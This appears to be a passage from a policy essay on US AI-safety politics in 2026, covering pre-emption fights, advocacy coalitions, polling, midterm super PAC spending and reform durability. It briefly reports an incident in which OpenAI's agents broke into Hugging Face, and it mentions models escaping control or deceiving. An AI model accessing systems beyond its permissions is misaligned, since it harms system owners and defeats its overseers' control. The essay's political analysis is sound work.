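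A floor gives the industry much less of what it wanted. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need one national standard. His best example is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would use to do it. He says such conflicts hit small businesses hardest, and he may be right. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports the association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, so it depends on the association's own assumptions about growth. The argument is also weaker for the FRONTIER Act than for laws on ordinary software, because any company that can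 afford to train a model of the size the act covers can probably afford to comply with several states' rules.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by early December Congress had not agreed on whether to override state laws at all. Fiefia, Schruers and Butler debated the question in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Butler didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year, Fiefia wasn't confident of one, and Schruers expected some movement but doubted how far it would go.

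Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding his veto takes two thirds of both houses. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) mentions another route, inserting AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass every year. That might need fewer Republicans, but it would repeat the tactic the ban's supporters tried in 2025.

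### The alliances of 2026

The broadest alliance formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, helped to organise. By late November, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They include Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious bodies. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the organisers wrote the text in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration has 33 principles, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34.

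Some of the principles are strict. The signers want off-switches on powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. They would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. They would also forbid systems that improve themselves autonomously, which would be very expensive for developers that are automating their own research. Other principles cover labels on AI-generated content, addictive chatbots, privacy and monopolies.

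Signing doesn't commit anyone to all of this. In the version the Future of Life Institute published, signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, used the same phrase and then published its own statement. The institute put work at the centre of the debate, asked for stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, and warned against treating AI adoption as inevitable. The loose wording let a union and a free-market conservative sign the same document, but it also means that a legislator can't tell from the names which signers would fight for the off-switch.

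The Alliance for a Better Future grew out of the 2025 fight. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn recalls that a small group of conservative policy experts organised against the ban in a group chat and stayed in touch afterwards. They adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passed robust protections of its own. He compares regulation to engineering that can't stop a river but can keep it from flooding a town. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the Alliance launched in March 2026 and planned to spend at least eight figures that year. Its members included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

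The Alliance's agenda covers families, workers and national security, including keeping billionaires from building AI that endangers the country, but children come first. When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard that same month, the Alliance promised to press for the strongest possible child safeguards in it, The Daily Signal reported. Congress could meet the terms of the slogan with a law that did a lot for children and very little about frontier models.

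Humans First, another conservative group, raised concerns much closer to those of safety researchers. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies signed its letter asking him to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. They compared such models to nuclear material and aircraft (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Bannon signed, as did dozens of pastors and local activists.

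Trump gave them part of what they asked for. On 2 June he signed an order that set up government review of the most advanced models but let companies decline it, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive had signed the letter, called on Congress to make the review compulsory, California Insider reported. Other conservatives thought compulsory approval was a mistake. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the same approach has held back promising medicines at the Food and Drug Administration. Both comparisons have some merit, and the choice between them depends on how many dangerous models an approval system would catch for each useful one it delayed.

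Some of the same organisations appear across these alliances, so counting letters overestimates how many separate groups are behind them. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists an official of the Future of Life Institute and a fellow of the Institute for Family Studies among those who signed the Humans First letter. Both organisations also backed the declaration, and the Institute for Family Studies belongs to the Alliance for a Better Future.

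Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group with supporters in both parties, has made the most specific requests about frontier models. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed reviewing models before deployment for dangers such as acquiring resources or carrying out AI research by themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ARI organised another letter, *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), which asked for an investigation supported by independent auditors.

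### Developers and their employees

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also asked for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees are valuable allies because a developer can't quickly replace its best researchers, and Christiano had expected engineers' preferences to put unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. But many employees own shares in their companies, and a long pause could make those shares worth much less.

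Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. It also reports that Musk, of xAI, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

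Altman's promise covered the evaluators, whose work doesn't have to slow a company down. He and Musk could agree with Amodei about pace without giving anything up until someone proposed an actual limit, and the White House accord they signed later that month didn't contain one. Agreeing about pace could still help if it led each company to expect restraint from its rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

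### Where each group might leave

The concerns and measures in this table are based on the groups' own documents. The breaking points are guesses about what would make each group stop supporting a law on frontier models.

| Group | Main concern | Preferred measure | Likely breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for a Better Future | Harm to children and families | Child safeguards for chatbots | A federal deal that protects children and drops the rest |
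| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Jobs and workers' bargaining power | Bargaining rights and a say in how employers use AI | A law that makes AI safer to use in place of workers |
| Humans First | Unaccountable technology companies, and dangers to the public | Mandatory testing and government approval | A direct request from Trump, or a regulator run by Democrats |
| State lawmakers such as Fiefia | Power to respond to new risks | State laws that survive federal ones | Broad pre-emption, even with strong federal rules |
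| Campaigns against data centres | Electricity bills, water and pollution | Limits on construction, or higher charges for owners | An owner who pays the bills or builds elsewhere |
| Future of Life Institute and ARI | Loss of control and other catastrophes | Independent review, and for the institute a ban on superintelligence for now | A deal without outside checks on frontier models |
| Anthropic | An unsafe race between developers | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | Rivals who carry on at full speed |

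A legislator could weaken the coalition by separately offering each group the measure listed for it in the third column. The FRONTIER Act's exception for laws on minors already does this for the Alliance, whether or not that was the intent. State lawmakers are harder to satisfy in a federal bill, but Trahan's floor would give them much of what they want.

### Whether these groups would pay for safety

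Most of the measures these groups prefer would do little about a frontier model that escapes its developer's control. An age check keeps children away from a chatbot but doesn't restrict how the developer trains its next model. Blocking a data centre might slow a developer slightly by making computing power scarcer in that area, but the developer might build in another state, and it would also need computing power for safety monitoring. The AI Now Institute published statements from a nurses' union and a Memphis pollution group that both wanted a different national plan for AI. The nurses' leader spoke about protecting patients from companies rushing for profit, and the Memphis campaigner spoke about the damage data centres do to poor communities. Both causes are reasonable, but neither funds research into deceptive models.

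Unions are a partial exception. If insurance workers negotiated a contract requiring an employee to approve every payment above $10,000, their employer would be paying for human review and couldn't easily cancel it when money was short. Few other groups can secure such a lasting commitment. However, a union mainly wants to protect jobs, so it could accept a contract that kept the reviewers but gave them only six seconds to review each claim.

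The 33 principles in the Pro-Human declaration include no call to fund safety research, but several, including independent oversight and safety standards, would make developers spend more on testing and control. So would the Humans First letter. These groups therefore appear to support safety spending as long as AI companies pay for it. That position is easy to hold because hardly any of their members would pay directly, and it is little evidence of whether they would support a tax to fund the same work.

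Requests for public money are much rarer. In its letter to the White House, ARI looks forward to a dedicated agency, created by Congress, with "the right technical talent and resources". Until then, ARI would rely on the government's existing centre for testing AI models, which works through voluntary agreements with developers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that testing by a body so close to the industry isn't independent enough, and calls for research capacity outside it. These requests come from specialists, and no union, church or parents' organisation in these alliances has made research funding its main demand.

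### The case for a broad alliance and the dilution objection

The 2025 vote is the best evidence for keeping the alliance broad. Researchers worried about catastrophe could not have won over four Republican senators by themselves. They succeeded because other people wanted the same result for different reasons. A broad alliance is also harder to dismiss. AFP reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the Future of Life Institute's work doomerism that would help China. That charge is much less convincing against a teachers' union or a pastor, and it is also hard to accuse those groups of wanting to keep start-ups out of the market.

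The dilution objection is that a safety measure can get lost among others, either in a bill or in the public's attention. The disagreement depends on how likely the measure is to survive into the final law. Suppose a narrow campaign for frontier audits has a 10% chance of producing a law, and a broad campaign for ten measures has a 40% chance. Legislators will probably drop some of the ten, so the broad campaign is more likely to secure audits only if a law that passes has more than a 25% chance of including them. A broad campaign may also create new opponents. A company that makes homework chatbots has no objection to audits of frontier models, but it might fund the opposition to a bill that also restricts chatbots.

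Events in 2026 suggest that q is low, though probably not zero. In September, when warnings about catastrophe were loudest, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a fairly weak measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. The FRONTIER Act, which would do far more about catastrophic risk, had 11 co-sponsors later that month. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) notes that candidates from both parties had campaigned on jobs, utility bills and children's safety, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, named energy costs among his priorities for 2027.

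This doesn't prove that the popular issues pushed frontier safety aside, because Congress might have ignored audits even if nobody had complained about electricity. The public's anger also gives legislators a reason to hold hearings on AI at all. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for every frontier developer, told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier because the public had become engaged and states had started to pass laws.

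Some allies also object to AI for reasons that no amount of safety spending would address. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things a person could do. Other Christians are less opposed, and a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly. Allies are similarly divided over whether frontier development should continue. A group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all of it, while others want developers to continue under supervision. The two sides can protest together against a company, but they would disagree about whether to release a new model that an auditor had declared safe.

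The sensible compromise is probably to keep the alliance broad when it needs to block something and to insist on a short list of measures when it tries to pass something. Incident reporting and independent audits are good candidates for the list. A parents' group can use a report of a chatbot's failure, and a union can use an audit of hiring software, so both would have their own reasons to support these measures. The safety groups would have to make sure the text explicitly covers frontier models, since an audit requirement limited to chatbots would satisfy many of their allies without addressing the danger that concerns the safety groups.

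### Alliances outside the United States

The American pairing of Bannon and Sanders may not be repeated in other countries. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 to see how parties talk about AI and work. They used a language model to classify how speakers thought AI would affect workers and what they wanted governments to do about it.

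| What speakers proposed | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Helping firms adopt AI, and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

The radical left was the clearest supporter of restricting AI, while greens were evenly divided between restricting and promoting it. Social democrats saw roughly as many threats as opportunities but leaned towards adoption. Earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, yet these parties, like mainstream conservatives, wanted AI to spread. An organiser seeking a left-right alliance in these parliaments would find few obvious partners on the right.

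Politicians hardly mention compensation in their speeches, though paying those who lose out is one of the standard ways to hold an alliance together. They may mention it more later, since few workers had lost a job to AI in the years the speeches cover.

Chueri and Törnberg studied speeches about work, which made up less than 1% of all speeches even in 2026. A party that wants firms to use AI could still vote for audits of frontier models. Some demands do overlap with human control. Green and left members of the German parliament, for example, have asked for human oversight of automated decisions about workers. What parties say in debates is also only a rough guide to how they vote. Among similar parties, the study found that those in government were more likely to promote AI and those in opposition were more likely to describe it as a threat. An opposition party that campaigners win over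 will therefore probably lose some of its enthusiasm for restrictions if it takes office.

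## Whether voters accept the cost

A party that calls for AI restrictions in opposition is less likely to drop them in office if its voters would punish it for doing so. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they approve of AI safety rules, but a politician also needs to know what voters would give up for those rules and whether the issue would change their votes. Salience, the weight an issue has in a person's vote, can be tiny even when almost everyone agrees about the issue. Suppose 80 out of 100 voters approve of a rule, and 50 would still approve if it raised their bills by $10 a month. Perhaps only two would switch parties over it, because the others care more about prices or immigration. A politician who repealed the rule would then lose only two votes, even though 80 voters approved of it.

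### Polls that name a price

Gallup asked American adults to choose between two positions on AI rules in a survey that ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, 2026). Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% chose maintaining the government's rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Only 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even at the expense of those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

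Gallup asked about maintaining rules but didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The 80% would therefore include anyone who liked the rules of 2025 and wanted no new ones, as well as anyone who mainly wanted companies to protect personal data.

Slower development is a drawback only for people who want fast development. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Many of the 57% would presumably welcome slower development.

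In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must have held this view while also being among the 80% willing to see AI develop more slowly. Their answers are better evidence than the 80% figure that voters would give something up for safety, because they accepted slower progress in something they valued. Many of them may still have assumed that the country could keep its rules and stay ahead.

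### How wording and a rival country change the answers

The Daily Beast's *Americans want companies to pump the brakes on AI* reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% preferred fast progress despite mistakes. This wording probably increased support for the cautious answer, because few people will tell a pollster that they favour mistakes.

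Groups that campaign for AI safety often ask poll questions that remind people why they might want it. TIME reported before the 2024 election that in polling by one such group, the AI Policy Institute, 82% of respondents wanted to slow AI down to account for the risk of an accidental catastrophe, and 8% wanted to speed it up. A question that mentions catastrophe but not lost benefits will tend to raise support for slowing down. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That condition makes the pause sound temporary, but nobody knows how long the proof would take.

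The AI Policy Institute has since tried to answer this criticism by testing several framings in one survey. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that a majority preferred binding oversight under every framing, and that 86% supported a guaranteed off switch. Approval therefore doesn't seem to depend on a single phrase. But the institute chose the framings, and an off switch sounds as if it would cost nothing.

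Mentioning China makes a larger difference. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a political group, asked voters about the pace of AI development before and after having them consider the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, though half still wanted limits.

| Poll | Source | For caution | For speed |
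|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | TIME | 82% | 8% |
| Gallup | Vigers and Lall | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris | The Daily Beast | 77% | 23% |
| New Majority, after the China prompt | America's New Majority Project | 50% | 33% |

The China prompt explains at most part of the gap between the last row and the others. Even before the prompt, 19% of New Majority's respondents wanted the fastest development, about twice the share in Gallup's poll. The two polls differed in wording, sponsor and date, any of which could explain that difference.

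Asking the same people twice is also a weak way to measure the effect of an argument, because they can guess that the pollster expects them to change their minds. A pollster could instead show the text about China to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers. The same method would show how much people are willing to pay. The pollster could tell one random group that an audit law would be free, a second that it would add $2 a month to the price of AI services, and a third that it would add $10, then measure how much support falls between groups.

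### Why the midterm win rates cannot be compared

The elections of 3 November 2026 offered a test of whether voters accept the cost of AI safety, and their choices had consequences. Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the elections. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited money on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. One network, Public First, wants stronger AI safeguards, while the other, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard.

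Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided at the time. WBJB's *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi Senate race* (2026) reports that Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost one of them by a few thousand votes, so the final total is probably 41 or 42 wins.

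Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won without help. This may explain why these win rates, 59% and 85%, appear to favour it. Suppose any candidate wins 95% of the time in a safe seat and 40% of the time in a contested one, whoever pays for the advertising. The example below uses an invented split between safe and contested seats.

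| | Safe seats | Contested seats | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 40 | 8 | 41.2 of 48 |
| Public First | 6 | 11 | 10.1 of 17 |

Both networks could have had nearly the same results without changing any votes. Measuring their influence would require knowing how each candidate would have done without the money.

The count also leaves out Leading the Future's best-known success, because the group spent money opposing a candidate in that race but had not backed the winner. The same race presumably counts as one of Public First's seven losses.

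In the closest races, a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI network was helping. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) covers two of these races, both won by Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-funded network Leading the Future spent about $260,000 through its Democratic arm on the winner, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost by about four points.

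Graham's loss was the industry's biggest failure in a competitive race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline", but the nickname may not explain the result, even in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrats also won Mississippi, which Trump had carried by 23 points, with a candidate who campaigned mainly on the cost of living. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Other big spenders did no better, including a Republican committee that spent more than $558 million on Senate races and lost its top five.

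Both AI networks had largely left the contested races by then. Sledge (2026) analysed filings up to late October in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Sledge's interviewees thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future gave a different reason, which could also be true. It said early money does more to make a candidate known and to shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

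The spending totals are less certain than the results. A tracker cited by Sataua counted $79 million of AI super PAC money across 68 House and Senate seats, but the two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million. The larger figure probably includes running costs and state races, such as the race for governor of Florida, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. All these figures predate the committees' post-election reports.

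### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's success came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had been the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on transparency for AI developers. He also campaigned for independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch. With 87% of the votes counted, he trailed Micah Lasher 35% to 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

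| Who spent the money | Which candidate it helped | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lasher, by attacking Bores | over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor | Lasher | at least $10 million |
| Public First's network | Bores | over $13 million |
| Two other super PACs | Bores | $5.8 million |
| Employees of AI companies, directly | Bores | over $450,000 |

Later reports put Public First's share at about $15 million. Including Bloomberg's money, the two candidates had roughly equal help, with $18 million or more for Lasher and a little over $19 million for Bores. The result looks like a very poor return for the safety groups if their spending is compared with Leading the Future's alone, because they spent more than twice as much.

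Lasher had other advantages. The district's retiring congressman and the governor, both of whom he had worked for, endorsed him. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the odds on a prediction market were 10% for Bores and 61% for Lasher. On the eve of the vote they were 31% and 68%. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, but the two were within four points of each other in the May polls, and Bores led in some of them. The attacks may have lost Bores votes, but they also turned a local contest into national news, and nobody can separate the two effects from these figures.

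The result is even weaker evidence of whether voters wanted AI safety, because both candidates offered some. Lasher supported a national halt to data centre construction and limits on government surveillance with AI, and after winning he said he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees, so voters who disliked Palantir could reject him even if they had no objection to the RAISE Act.

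Leading the Future also wanted to warn other politicians. A crypto industry group had spent over $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and his defeat probably made others more careful. But Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, also won seats in Congress with Public First's help. After the Bores race, amid protests from his employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, about three times what the group had spent to beat Bores.

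### Whose money paid for the safety side

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, has argued that the group can manage with less money than its rival, Leading the Future, because public opinion is on its side. Polls mostly support his claim about public opinion. But by its own count, Public First ended up spending more than its rival, and much of its known support came from people who work in AI.

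Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the super PACs. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company had forbidden the use of its money to influence federal elections, although many news reports had assumed the donation would pay for election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions.

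The donation can still affect elections despite the restriction. A non-profit of this kind may spend money on candidates if that isn't its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $20 million on educating the public, it can spend almost $20 million from other donors on campaigns. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have to divide those donors' money between the two. An advertisement can also help a politician without telling anyone how to vote. The non-profit ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards.

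Anthropic's staff could give as private citizens. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, Sledge reports. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had also made 302 donations directly to campaigns, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. These totaled more than $880,000 and averaged over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of their largest donors seemed to work on safety. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic's staff, and Wiener received more than $110,000.

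Candidates decide how to spend direct contributions, so a dollar given this way can be worth more than a dollar from a super PAC. But the law limits a person to $7,000 per candidate across the primary and general elections, so Bores's $186,000 must have come from at least 27 donors. Few people outside a well-paid industry can afford several gifts of that size.

Leading the Future's funding was at least as concentrated. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $25 million each. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, adds that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog considers this a breach of disclosure rules.

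The safety side can fairly claim that most of the public shares its view, but not that the public paid for its campaign or chose its demands. Olson's theory of free riding predicts the public's failure to pay. Wealthy donors can make up the shortfall, but they also decide which safety measures get advertised, and a donor who works for a frontier developer may not choose the ones that would cost the developer most.

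Neither side can be sure that the candidates it supports will back its policies. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Such statements suggest that politicians who take the industry's money still worry about voters.

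### How much AI weighed in the vote

Most voters told exit pollsters that AI would do harm. The share was two thirds in NBC's exit poll, according to NDTV Profit. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* gives lower figures for individual states, with 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi. Two thirds may be somewhat high as a national figure, since 57% said in NBC's March poll that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

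Polls differ on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters, depending on the question. In exit polls, 56% of voters called them "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1% named them the most important issue. In a Gallup poll, they ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change.

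These results are compatible because a voter can call any number of issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. CBS News reports that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and a similar share said the same about the cost of living. The 56% figure is low by comparison. Some people will also say an issue matters simply because the pollster brought it up.

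Polls that ask voters to choose their single most important issue can miss concern about AI. In CNN's exit poll, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). These shares add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not among the choices. A voter who blamed a data centre for a high electricity bill might also have chosen "the economy".

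How people voted is better evidence than what they said influenced them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opponents of data centres mostly backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway.

Even an issue that few voters prioritize can decide a very close race. Suppose a million people vote, 0.5% of them decide on AI alone, and three quarters of that group choose the same candidate. That candidate gets 3,750 of their votes and the opponent gets 1,250, a lead of 2,500. Mississippi's Senate race was close enough for a lead of that size to matter, but few races are that close. A legislator with a comfortable majority has much less to fear from voters who care about AI.

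### What the voters were worried about

Voters who say that AI will harm society may fear layoffs, higher electricity bills, chatbots that hurt children, or machines that nobody can control. The exit-poll results on harm don't separate these fears, and only some of them lead to support for safety spending that keeps frontier models under human control.

The strongest evidence of voters' views is on data centres, because people voted on them directly. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, so they don't amount to a national vote against AI. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* lists complaints about electricity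 costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. But views on data centres are connected to views on AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one.

Many voters also fear that AI will eliminate jobs, though often not their own. In a Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters in November 2025, 58% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, and 10% expected the opposite. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports that only 12% of employed voters were extremely concerned about their own jobs, while 29% were not concerned at all. That may be one reason AI ranks so low among voters' priorities. Both could change quickly if layoffs spread, but workers might then ask for wage insurance or limits on automation before they asked for audits of frontier models.

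The evidence about children and loss of control comes mostly from politicians and advocacy groups. Andrews promised more protection for children online, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction after his victory. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people rated "replacement" and "extinction" among the best reasons not to develop advanced AI. But the institute wrote the list of reasons, and someone can agree that extinction is a good reason for caution without having thought about it before the interview.

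The campaign was also a rough test of the argument about China. Trump had insisted that the United States must put winning the AI race first. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, as saying afterwards that the message "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. One lobbyist's opinion is weak evidence, but it fits the New Majority poll, in which half of voters still wanted limits after thinking about China.

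The votes on data centres come closest to showing that people will accept a cost. In CBS polling earlier in the year, more people thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Some of those who voted against one were therefore probably turning down money for their own town. But they expected benefits they could see in return, such as lower bills or a quieter neighbourhood. A safeguard on a frontier model only reduces the chance of a disaster that most people have never experienced.

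For some safeguards, voters' willingness to pay may hardly matter. If computing made up the whole price of a $20 monthly subscription and the developer passed on the full increase, Anthropic's newer filters would add about 20 cents, while its 2025 filters would have added about $4.74. Very few people would change their vote over 20 cents, and most would never learn why the price had gone up. Voters would be much more likely to notice a common rule that delayed new models for years, especially if another country released better ones in the meantime. Gallup's 80% agreed to slower development in general, but the question didn't specify how many years it might take or mention a country that might get ahead.

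## How support for safety spending lasts or lapses

Customers who never notice a 20-cent safeguard won't campaign to remove it or to keep it. The developers that pay for safety rules will still have lobbyists after most voters have moved on to other issues. Once a majority has passed a safety law, its supporters have to defend it each time someone tries to weaken it.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied this problem in his book *Reforms at Risk* (2008). Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) explains that the book covers reforms meant to benefit the general public, and that these reforms often have several powerful groups against them and none behind them. Rules on catastrophic AI risk fit that description well.

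### The years after a law passes

After a law passes, a new majority may win the next election, and the law's opponents can try again in the courts, the agencies or the next legislature. Republicans never managed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but it lost its requirement to buy insurance and several of its main cost controls. The people who would defend a law also move on. Kamarck, who ran a government reform programme under President Clinton, writes in *Reinventing Reform* that leaders are often out of power by the time a reform produces results.

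In a Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik cites research on how long American federal programmes survive. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. Over the ten years, these chances compound to 10% for ending and 33% to 40% for either outcome. The risk falls after about a decade. According to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, it rises when the party balance in Congress differs from the balance when the programme began.

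The figures on outright endings come from spending programmes, so a rule that costs companies money may end more often. Some changes are also improvements. Patashnik and Zelizer add that laws with more votes against them are more likely to face amendment later. California's SB 813 passed the state senate unanimously, which is a good start by that measure, but the scheme is voluntary, so developers have little reason to attack it.

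### Groups that depend on a policy

Patashnik argues that some reforms survive because they change the politics around them, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. A reform lasts longer if it gives an organised group something to lose, if businesses make investments that pay off only while it continues, and if it breaks up the institutions its opponents relied on.

Two American reforms show the difference. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition, so they soon had no office to ask for protection. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but left the usual process for passing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists used it to put loopholes back.

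Spreading benefits too thinly can leave a policy without defenders. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was first planned for about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 districts eligible without raising the total budget, and no district got enough to care when the programme disappeared. A $20 million AI safety fund could have the same problem if it were split among 400 universities, because few would fight for $50,000 each. Ten research centres with $2 million each would have staff whose jobs depended on the fund.

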